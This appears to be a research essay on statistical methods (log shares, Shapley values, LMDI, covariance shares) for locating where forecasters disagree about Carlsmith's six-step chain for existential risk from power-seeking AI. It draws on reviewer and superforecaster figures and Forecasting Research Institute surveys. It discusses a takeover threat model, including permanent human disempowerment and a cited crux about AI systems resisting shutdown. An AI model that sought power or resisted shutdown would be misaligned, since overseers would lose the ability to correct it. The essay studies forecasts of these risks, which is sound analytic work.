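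| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 40 | 0.96 | 30% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 35 | 2.08 | 65% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 55 | 0.86 | 27% |
| Product | 5.14% | 0.21% | 4.93 | 3.20 | 100% |

Carlsmith's product is 24.6 times the superforecasters', and the fifth step accounts for almost two thirds of that gap on the log scale. Ranked by difference in percentage points, the sixth step would come first, at 55 points, followed by the fourth and then the fifth. But the fifth step's drop from 40% to 5% is proportionally by far the largest of the three.

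The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which makes the gap between their totals smaller. Those steps therefore have a combined share of −22%, and the shares of the last three add up to 122%. If the superforecasters had used his figures for the first three steps and their own for the rest, their product would have been half as large and the gap would have been 49-fold. Persuading them that advanced AI is further off than they think would lower their total and move it further from his.

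Carlsmith and the superforecasters roughly agree on the chance that misbehaving AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Multiplying the probabilities up to the fourth step gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely that people would have reason to build such systems and find safe ones much harder to make, but they thought it less likely that this would lead to a disaster on that scale. The two disagree mainly about whether the disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave 5%.

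### When the steps do not multiply to the stated total

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.21%, but their overall probability for all six steps was 1%, almost five times as high. Rounding explains little of this, since even 0.5%, the lowest value that rounds to 1%, would be more than twice the product.

Multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 80% and 10%, another gives 10% and 80%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. The three people's products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. Multiplying averages has the same problem, though here the result is too high. The average for each step is 33%, so the averages multiply to 11%, while the average of the three products is 5.7%.

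Geometric means do not have this problem, because multiplying the geometric means for each step gives the geometric mean of the products. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and taking it amounts to averaging their logarithms. In the example, it is 20% for each step and 4% for the products, and 20% of 20% is 4%. However, one extremely low answer can pull a geometric mean down a long way.

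One person's estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but put the overall probability at 65%. People sometimes trust their direct judgement of the overall probability more than the product.

Anyone dividing a gap between stated totals should therefore include a residual for whatever the steps leave unexplained. If T_B is the total that B states, then

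ln(P_A / T_B) = Σ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ) + ln(P_B / T_B)

For Carlsmith and the superforecasters, this comes to 1.637 = 3.203 − 1.566. The residual (1.566) is almost as large as the gap between their totals (1.637), and the log ratio of the fifth step alone is 127% of that gap.

The published medians are not enough to determine which steps the residual belongs to. If all of it belonged to the fifth step, the superforecasters would in effect be giving that step a probability of 24% instead of 5%. Its log ratio would fall from 2.08 to 0.51, below those of the fourth and sixth steps. The 65% share is correct for a hypothetical forecaster who holds the median view on every step, but it is weaker evidence about the real forecasters, whose individual answers varied widely.

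### Adopting one figure at a time

A simple way to look for the source of a disagreement is to have one side adopt the other's figure for a single step and see how far the total moves. The size of the move depends on which side does this. If Carlsmith accepts the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth step, his total falls by 4.5 points, from 5.1% to 0.6%. If they accept his 40%, theirs rises by only 1.5 points, from 0.2% to 1.7%. The changes differ because each side multiplies the same 35-point gap by the product of its own figures for the other five steps, which is 12.8% for Carlsmith and 4.2% for the superforecasters.

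A website built at AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, automates such comparisons. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, it arranges possible futures as a tree. The first branching separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it does not, and the probability of catastrophe is the sum over the two branches:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

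Further branches divide the cases by whether the danger comes mainly from one AI system or several, whether a single dangerous system has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to occur. Users enter their own probabilities, and a sensitivity analysis calculates the derivative of the total with respect to each one.

The site also has a "crux analysis" that compares two people, A and B. For each point on the tree, it shows how far each person's total would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's estimate for that point alone. In Herrington's example, A puts the risk from a world with several dangerous AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure moves A's total by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting A's figure moves B's by 2.4. Dividing these movements by the five-point difference shows that A gives that kind of world a probability of 44% and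 B gives it 48%, which is why the two results are close.

Agreement on one point can also push two totals further apart. Herrington describes someone who is more pessimistic than another person on every question but one, and who becomes even more pessimistic overall by adopting the other person's answer to that question. The same would happen to Carlsmith if he accepted the superforecasters' 58% for the third step, which would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.4%.

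The map comes with ready-made worldviews for well-known people in the debate, but these are AI-generated guesses from public statements, and the people have not endorsed them. Comparing these worldviews therefore does not establish what those people disagree about. The method can also find only disagreements that the tree has a branch for. One commenter objected that the tree left out how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously.

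Another drawback of single swaps in a chain is that their effects don't add up to the gap, which here is 4.9 points. If Carlsmith adopts each of the superforecasters' six figures separately, returning to his own each time, the movements towards their estimate add up to a net 6.5 points. The total is only 2.0 points if the superforecasters adopt his figures in the same way.

### Averaging over every order

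Making the swaps cumulatively solves that problem, because replacing all of one person's figures with the other's closes the whole gap. But the share of the gap assigned to each figure then depends on the order of the swaps. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, show this with an example from business forecasting. A model predicts sales of 16 units at $2 each, or $32, but the company actually sells 10 units at $1 each, or $10. Correcting the price first takes the forecast from $32 to $16, and correcting the volume then takes it to $10, so the price error appears to account for $16 of the $22 gap and the volume error for $6. If the volume is corrected first, the volume error appears to account for $12 and the price error for $10.

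The reason is an interaction. If the price is too high by ΔP and the volume by ΔV, and the true values are P and V, the gap is

P × ΔV + V × ΔP + ΔP × ΔV

The last term, here $6, exists only because both numbers are wrong, and whichever correction comes first receives all of it.

The effect is much larger in Carlsmith's chain, which has six steps and therefore 720 possible orders. Suppose he first adopts the superforecasters' higher figures for steps 1 to 3, which raises his total to 10.3%. Adopting their 5% for step 5 then lowers it by 9.0 percentage points, nearly twice the whole gap. If he instead starts with their lower figures for steps 4 and 6, the same change to step 5 lowers his total by only 0.7 points.

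Economists found the same problem in official statistics. In *Structural decomposition techniques* (1998), Dietzenbacher and Los split a change in the Dutch economy between 1986 and 1992 in 24 equally valid ways and found that the results varied greatly. The usual remedy is to calculate a step's contribution in every order and take the average. This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group among its members. In a chain of n steps, the contribution of step i is

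φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ (change in P when step i switches)

where the sum runs over all n! orders. In the sales example it gives $13 to price and $9 to volume.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, set out four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The contributions add up to the total. An input that never makes a difference receives nothing. Two inputs that always make the same difference receive the same amount. An input's contribution to the sum of two quantities is the sum of its contributions to each.

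These properties make the average a reasonable convention, but they do not show that it is the right way to describe a disagreement. Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, notes that Shapley's proof concerned players who either join a game or stay out. Extending the proof to functions of ordinary numbers takes nine assumptions instead of Shapley's three, and people who use the average accept those assumptions, perhaps without knowing it.

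Averaging also discards information. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) examines a common method of explaining differences between two groups, in which the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. The Shapley value is the simple average of the two answers, so it doesn't show whether they agree or conflict. For the fifth step, an average would hide that Carlsmith's estimate would move three times as far if he adopted the superforecasters' figure as theirs would if they adopted his.

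### Turning log shares into percentage points

On the log scale no averaging is necessary, because every order gives the same answer. The drawback is that few people think in logarithms, and a share of 65% does not say how many points of probability it stands for. Energy economists have a method for converting one into the other, the logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI. They use it to divide a change in a country's energy use or emissions among causes such as economic growth, a shift between industries and better technology. The logarithmic mean of two different positive numbers x and y is

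L(x, y) = (x − y) / (ln x − ln y)

Multiplying the log-ratio identity by the logarithmic mean of the two totals gives

P_A − P_B = Σ L(P_A, P_B) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Each term is now in percentage points, and the terms sum exactly to the gap. For Carlsmith and the superforecasters, the logarithmic mean is 4.93 / 3.20, or 1.54 points for each unit of log ratio. The fifth step therefore accounts for 2.08 × 1.54 = 3.2 of the 4.9 points.

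An earlier comparison had found the method preferable to its rivals when *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) offered a practical guide to it. Wang and Yang (2023), in *Decomposition analysis applied to energy and emissions*, report that it has become the most widely used method in its branch of the field. The International Energy Agency also uses it, according to slides from the IEA (2019). Most of this work compares one year with another, but Wang and Yang also describe studies that divide the difference between two future scenarios, which is closer to comparing two people's forecasts.

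Mei and Lin show that applying Shapley's method to the logarithm of a product gives each factor's log ratio, and that LMDI rescales these ratios so that they add up to the gap in ordinary units. LMDI keeps the first three of Shapley's properties but generally loses the fourth. In the sales example, it assigns $13.11 to price and $8.89 to volume, almost the same as the Shapley value.

The next table applies all four methods to the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. The entries are new calculations, in percentage points. A negative number means agreeing on the step would widen the gap or the step offsets part of it.

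| Step | Carlsmith adopts their figure | They adopt Carlsmith's figure | Shapley value | LMDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | −1.19 | −0.04 | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | −2.31 | −0.06 | −0.90 | −0.57 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 3.16 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 4.50 | 1.46 | 3.13 | 3.20 |
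| 6. An existential catastrophe | 2.97 | 0.29 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| Sum | 6.49 | 1.96 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Every column ranks the steps in the same order, from the fifth at the top to the third at the bottom, because in a single chain all four methods give a larger number to a step with a larger ratio aᵢ / bᵢ. The movement is P_A × (1 − bᵢ / aᵢ) for Carlsmith's swaps and P_B × (aᵢ / bᵢ − 1) for the superforecasters', and both rise with the ratio. LMDI multiplies every log ratio by the same positive number. For the Shapley value, any two steps can be compared by switching one or the other while the rest of the chain stays the same, and switching the step with the larger ratio always gives the larger product. The ranking can reverse only when the steps are switched in a single arbitrary order, as happened with price and volume.

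The choice of method therefore affects the amounts but not the ranking. Someone who wants to know what would happen if Carlsmith changed his mind about the fifth step should use the 4.5 points. The 3.2 points from LMDI are a share of the gap, not a prediction of how anyone's estimate would change, and are expressed in units easier to read than logarithms.

All the logarithmic methods are sensitive to very small numbers. Mei and Lin, following the energy literature, replace zeros with a tiny positive number and try several values to see whether the result changes. This works less well for beliefs. If the superforecasters had given the fifth step 0%, its log share would be 84% if we replaced the zero with 0.1%, and 92% if we replaced it with 0.0001%.

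Even a figure above zero may be little more than a placeholder. The original data from the superforecasters' individual reviews listed one of them as answering 0.01% to several questions. Carlsmith read that person's review and decided that the entries should be changed, with corrections including "Less than .5%" and no answer. The difference hardly matters for a median, but 0.01% and 0.5% are 3.9 apart on the log scale, more than the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

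### Finding a disagreement without resolving it

The fifth step has the largest log share, but that doesn't show whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters are right about it, or how hard it would be to change either side's mind. Moving the superforecasters from 5% to 40% on the fifth step would take evidence that favoured it by 12.7 to one. Moving them from 40% to 95% on the sixth would take evidence of 28.5 to one, although that step has less than half the fifth's log share. Carlsmith had changed his estimates only a little when he published the superforecasters' results. Their written arguments had not moved him much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did, but he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

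In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, to test whether a sustained search for the source of a disagreement would reduce it. The 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants had eight weeks to read, forecast and argue with each other online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked them to look for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and were expected to change each side's estimate of the risk by 2100 as much as possible.

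The two sides barely converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

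One of the best cruxes identified was whether tests before 2030 would show that AI systems can operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement was about events too far in the future for any near-term question to settle.

Some of the participants' disagreements, such as whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger, resemble the later steps of Carlsmith's chain. But they also disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, a question on which the superforecasters in the Good Judgment review were less sceptical than Carlsmith. A proper comparison is impossible because the two groups did not estimate a shared chain. The institute also defined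 the catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world where many people were alive but powerless would not count.

Some of the disagreement came from broad assumptions that would affect someone's estimates for several steps at once. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent one has often led to the extinction of others. Log shares would divide the influence of either assumption among the steps it affects, and a debate about the step with the largest share might not change the assumption itself.

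The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.3, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

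## Dividing the spread within a group

Ten people form 45 pairs, each with its own gap and log shares. Statisticians measure disagreement across a whole group with the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. For a chain, the natural choice is the variance of ln P, because ln P is the sum of the logs of the step probabilities.

### Variance and covariance shares

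The variance of a sum has a standard formula, which for a chain is

Var(ln P) = Σ Var(ln pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(ln pᵢ, ln pⱼ)

The second sum counts each pair of steps once. The covariance of two steps is positive if people who give a high figure for one tend to give a high figure for the other, and negative if they tend to give a low one. Suppose three people answer 20%, 40% and 80% for one step and 80%, 40% and 20% for another. They disagree widely about both steps, but all three reach a product of 16% because the negative covariance term cancels the two variances.

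Each covariance belongs to two steps at once, so dividing the variance among the steps requires a rule for splitting it. The simplest rule gives half to each. A step then receives its own variance plus its covariance with every other step, and these add up to its covariance with ln P. Dividing by the total gives the step's covariance share:

Cov(ln pᵢ, ln P) / Var(ln P)

The shares sum to 1. A step has a negative share if the people with higher totals tend to give it lower probabilities.

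The economists Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare used this measure in 1997 to study why workers produce so much more in some countries than in others. In their model, output per worker is the product of productivity and a term for physical and human capital, so the logarithms of the two factors add up to the logarithm of output, as they do for the steps in a chain. A factor's share is the percentage by which we should expect it to be higher in one country than in another when output per worker is 1% higher. Likewise, a step with a covariance share of 47% is, on average, about 0.47% higher for a person whose P is 1% higher.

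With only two people, the covariance share is the same as the log share. In a larger group, it is the average of all the pairs' log shares, weighted by the square of the log ratio between each pair's two totals. A pair whose totals differ by a factor of 100 has four times the weight of a pair whose totals differ by a factor of 10, so people with extreme totals have a great deal of influence.

### Carlsmith and nine of his reviewers

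*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, December 2021) lists the probabilities given by the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. The table below includes everyone who gave a figure for all six steps, including Carlsmith. The last two columns are new calculations, and the final one shows how much of the variance in ln P comes from each person's distance from the mean.

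| Person | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe systems harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 8% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 6% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 3% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 2% |
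| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 78% |

Three reviewers are missing from the table because their answers don't fit the calculation. Nate Soares replaced the six steps with three of his own. David Wallace gave no figure for the sixth step. An anonymous computer scientist gave none for the third and answered several others with inequalities such as "far below 1%". Soares put the overall risk above 77%, higher than anyone in the table, and the computer scientist put it below 0.001%, so leaving them out affects both ends of the range. David Thorstad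 would look less isolated if the computer scientist's answers were usable.

The next table gives each step's covariance share, calculated in four ways. The first column of shares includes all ten people, the second leaves out Thorstad, and the other two keep him but reduce his influence by methods described below.

| Step | All ten | Without Thorstad | Lowest figure raised | Pairs weighted by gap |
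|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 1% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 9% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 47% | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 6% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 36% | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 0% | 11% | 3% | 3% |

With all ten people included, the third and fifth steps account for 83% of the spread, and the feasibility of advanced AI seems to matter little. Without Thorstad, those two steps account for half of the spread, in almost equal shares, and feasibility rises from fifth place to third. The second step, on incentives, falls from third place to last.

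One person can have this much effect because the variance squares his distance from everyone else. Thorstad is in nine of the 45 pairs, and those nine account for 88% of the total squared distance between pairs. Without him, the variance falls from 15.7 to 2.3. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures a typical distance from the group's mean, which in terms of P shrinks from a factor of 52 to a factor of 4.6. The group's geometric mean rises from 1.4% to 4.7%.

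Among the other nine people, answers on the fourth step vary the most on the log scale, but that step does not have the largest share. Its spread is wide mainly because the anonymous engineer put it at 10%. But the engineer gave 80% or more for the first, third and fifth steps, and so ended up near the middle of the group. Low answers on the third step more often came from people who also gave low answers on other steps. Garfinkel, for example, was well below most of the group on the first, third and fifth steps.

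The separate variances of the six steps make up only 50% of the total variance among these nine people, and 43% when Thorstad is included. The rest comes from covariances between steps, which would be near zero if each person's answers were unrelated across steps. The covariance formula divides each covariance equally between the two steps involved. This equal split is only a convention and, like log shares, hides any broad assumption behind several answers.

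### Thorstad's low figures

Thorstad's answers arguably represent the group's main disagreement. He is a philosopher who has written critically about arguments for existential risk, and his objections match his numbers. In his review, he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the technical name for Carlsmith's claim that power is useful for almost any ambitious goal. This claim is central to the third step, which Thorstad put at 0.1%. He also doubted that AI would permanently disempower humanity and put that step at 0.5%.

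Thorstad (2026) defends this opinion in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes one strong enough. If he is right, the argument fails at a step that most of the other reviewers thought more likely than not. Deleting his row as an outlier would remove an objection that a study of disagreement ought to find.

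His total is also less unusual outside this group. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, at least a tenth of the superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction at 0.00002% or lower. The comparison is loose because the tournament asked about extinction by 2100, while Carlsmith's chain ends in 2070 and includes outcomes in which people survive. But it suggests that the reviewers, chosen for their interest in the report, were a narrow sample of opinion, and that other samples would contain more people as sceptical as Thorstad.

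The case for treating him as an outlier rests on how imprecise the numbers are. Aschenbrenner and the other reviewers were asked for rough subjective probabilities. Roughness makes little difference among numbers like 40% and 65%, but rounding 0.5% down to 0.1% divides P by five, and few people have practice telling those two probabilities apart. Thorstad's argument also doesn't settle which small number is right. Finding every defence of a thesis inadequate is a reason to doubt the thesis, but the same doubt could lead one philosopher to 5% and another to 0.1%.

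Thorstad's exact figures are open to question, but he would still be far from the rest of the group if they were much higher. If he had put both steps at 5%, his product would have been 500 times higher, at 0.011%, and he would still have accounted for 55% of the variance.

One reader of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* laughed at Thorstad's total and recommended calibration training, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who spreads their belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them almost none, though this reader also found some of the table's numbers ridiculous. Garfinkel was surprised by his own total of 0.4%. Before multiplying, he would have guessed a couple of per cent, and he thought the long chain might have biased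 the result downwards. If so, a low product may overstate how far someone is from the others, even if they endorse every figure in it.

Track records are little help in deciding whose estimates to discount. Once the first questions could be scored, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their beliefs about existential risk. Nobody can yet use track records to show that very low estimates are mistaken.

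Whether Thorstad is an outlier depends on the scale. In percentage points, his estimate is less than half a point from Garfinkel's, and Kokotajlo's 44% is the extreme one. Kokotajlo's estimate would account for 56% of the variance in P itself, and Thorstad's for only 6%. On the log scale, Thorstad is the outlier, because his estimate is 18,000 times lower than Garfinkel's, while Kokotajlo's is only about 100 times higher.

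### Reducing one person's influence

The last two columns of the table of shares use methods that don't require deciding whether Thorstad belongs in the group. The first is winsorising, a standard way to limit the effect of extreme values. Here it raises the lowest figure on each step to match the second lowest. Thorstad's 0.1% for the third step becomes Garfinkel's 15%, and his 0.5% for the fifth becomes Aschenbrenner's 20%. He is still the most sceptical member of the group, but his product is now 0.3%. The drawback is that the calculation no longer uses his actual beliefs.

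The second method keeps every figure but changes the weights. It weights each pair's log shares by the log ratio of the pair's totals instead of the square of that log ratio, so a pair whose totals differ by a factor of 100 has only twice the weight of a pair whose totals differ by a factor of 10. Thorstad still has more influence than anyone else, but the shares move somewhat closer to those of the other nine.

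The third and fifth steps have the two largest shares in all four columns, however Thorstad's answers are treated. The first step's share ranges from 1% to 20% depending on that treatment. Reviewers differed widely on this step, which concerns when advanced AI might arrive. Aschenbrenner put it at 25% and the anonymous engineer put it at 90%. Reporting only the 1% share would hide that disagreement.

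With only ten people, a difference of a few points between two shares means little. The individual answers behind *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* are public and could provide a second, larger sample. Anyone using them would first have to deal with placeholder entries such as the 0.01% answers that Carlsmith corrected.

### Zeros and very small numbers

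If one person answers 0% for any step, the variance of ln P is undefined for the whole group. Dropping that person removes the most sceptical view, and replacing the zero with a small number is as arbitrary as it is with two people. If Thorstad had answered 0% for the third step and an analyst had replaced it with one in a million, that step's covariance share would have been 66% instead of 47%.

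Zeros do occur in practice. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of the 163 people who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero, and that six of those seven were superforecasters.

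Grilo left the zeros out of his averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though he supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically small number. The exclusion is understandable, but it makes the superforecasters seem to agree more than they did. Even without the zeros, the highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Ranges like this depend on one or two people, so percentiles describe the group better. Grilo's figures imply that 5% of the non-zero estimates were below about 0.0001% and 5% were above 37%, which is almost 400,000 times higher. The choice of average makes much less difference than the disagreement among forecasters, since the ordinary mean of the annual risk from AI is 22 times the geometric mean.

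The gap between the groups was smaller too. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a factor of 8. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of 37, and for extinction by 2030 they were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a factor of 200. Earlier deadlines have a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio, because their much lower probabilities leave more room for large ratios.

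### How the wording changes the answer

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey accompanying the tournament, college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. It also gave them examples to compare with, including a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

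For AI, changing the question reduced the public's median by a factor of 600,000, or 13.3 on the log scale. This drop is almost as large as the gap of 14.5 between Kokotajlo and Thorstad, the most and least worried of the ten people in Carlsmith's table.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which had more effect. People who see a percentage sign may think mainly of numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may draw them towards odds of one in millions. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving rare examples as percentages and common ones as odds. The result also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth or to what the respondents believe, and many may have had no particular number in mind before they were asked.

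Experts and superforecasters are probably harder to sway, because many experts had settled opinions before the tournament and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could matter. If a different format lowered one reviewer's answer for one step by a factor of 10, that reviewer's ln P would fall by 2.3, which is more than the standard deviation among the nine people other than Thorstad.

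### The 2026 survey

The institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. The variance of people's best guesses does not include this second half.

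The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey wave run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked participants about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The last two columns below are new calculations.

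| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the ratios show how much their estimates depend on the speed of AI progress, rather than how far apart two people are. That assumption changes the median estimate of risk by 2050 by a factor of 5, slightly more than the typical distance of 4.6 among the nine people in Carlsmith's table when Thorstad is excluded. Two experts who agreed about the danger in each scenario could still disagree considerably about the overall risk if one expected rapid progress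 and the other slow.

The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 70%, a ratio of 1.13. The general public's median was 35%. In their written explanations of the larger catastrophe, forecasters widely agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith considered the same possibility when he estimated his fifth step, which has one of the two largest covariance shares among his reviewers.

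## When the step probabilities are themselves uncertain

Someone who puts a step at 40% may add that 20% or 60% would also be reasonable. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six of his steps. A probability already expresses uncertainty, so a range of probabilities needs explaining. The range can describe the figures one person might settle on after more research, or the figures different informed people give today.

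A person who has to bet needs a single number. If they think there is a 40% chance that the best figure is 70% and a 60% chance that it is 45%, they should bet as if the probability were the weighted arithmetic mean, 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%. If the ranges for different steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so Carlsmith's 5.1% stays the same when each of his figures becomes a range with that figure as its mean. The ranges affect only how far P might be from 5.1%.

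### How uncertainty builds up along a chain

Call the mean of step i's range mᵢ and its standard deviation sᵢ, and let cᵢ = sᵢ / mᵢ, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. The mean of the step's square is mᵢ² + sᵢ², or mᵢ² × (1 + cᵢ²). For independent steps these means multiply too:

mean of P² = Π mᵢ² × (1 + cᵢ²)

Dividing by the square of P's mean, which is Π mᵢ², and subtracting 1 gives

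relative variance of P = Π (1 + cᵢ²) − 1

The relative variance is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Suppose each of Carlsmith's figures has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The relative variance of P is then 0.21, and its square root is 0.46, so P has a standard deviation of 2.4 points around its mean of 5.1%. Learning the exact figure for the third step (40%) would reduce the 0.46 to 0.38, while learning it for the sixth step (95%) would reduce it only to 0.45.

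A step near certainty can never contribute much to this total. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its own square, so the mean of the step's square is at most m, and its variance is at most m − m². Dividing by m² gives

c² ≤ (1 − m) / m

The limit is 0.05 for a step with a mean of 95% and 19 for a step with a mean of 5%. A step reaches the limit only if further research would show the step to be either certain or impossible. Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + c² ≤ 1/m, where 1/m is the step's maximum upward factor.

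The variance of the logarithm has no such limit. One step's probability might have a 99% chance of being 96% and a 1% chance of being one in a million, which gives it a mean of 95% and a c² of only 0.01. A second step's probability, equally likely to be 20% or 60%, has a c² of 0.25. But the log variance is 1.9 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, so the two measures rank the steps in opposite orders. Changing the one in a million to one in a billion raises the first step's log variance to 4.2 and has almost no effect on its c².

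Uncertainty also lowers the geometric mean of P, because low values lower an average of logarithms more than high values raise it. When the ranges are narrow, the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean multiplied by exp(−½ Σ cᵢ²). With a standard deviation of ten percentage points on each step, Carlsmith's P has a geometric mean a little under 4.7%, close to its arithmetic mean of 5.1%. With much wider ranges, the two means can differ by a factor of six or more.

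### The Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Many published estimates are large, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

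Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses. In their simplest example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 10%, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 with intelligent life on average, and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ probability of having none.

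Now suppose each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20%. The average number of inhabited stars is still 100, but in a simulation the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. For each factor c² is one third, so the relative variance of the product is (4/3)⁹ − 1, or 12.3, and the standard deviation is 3.5 times the mean. A few combinations of values give thousands of inhabited stars and keep the average high, while many others give fewer than one.

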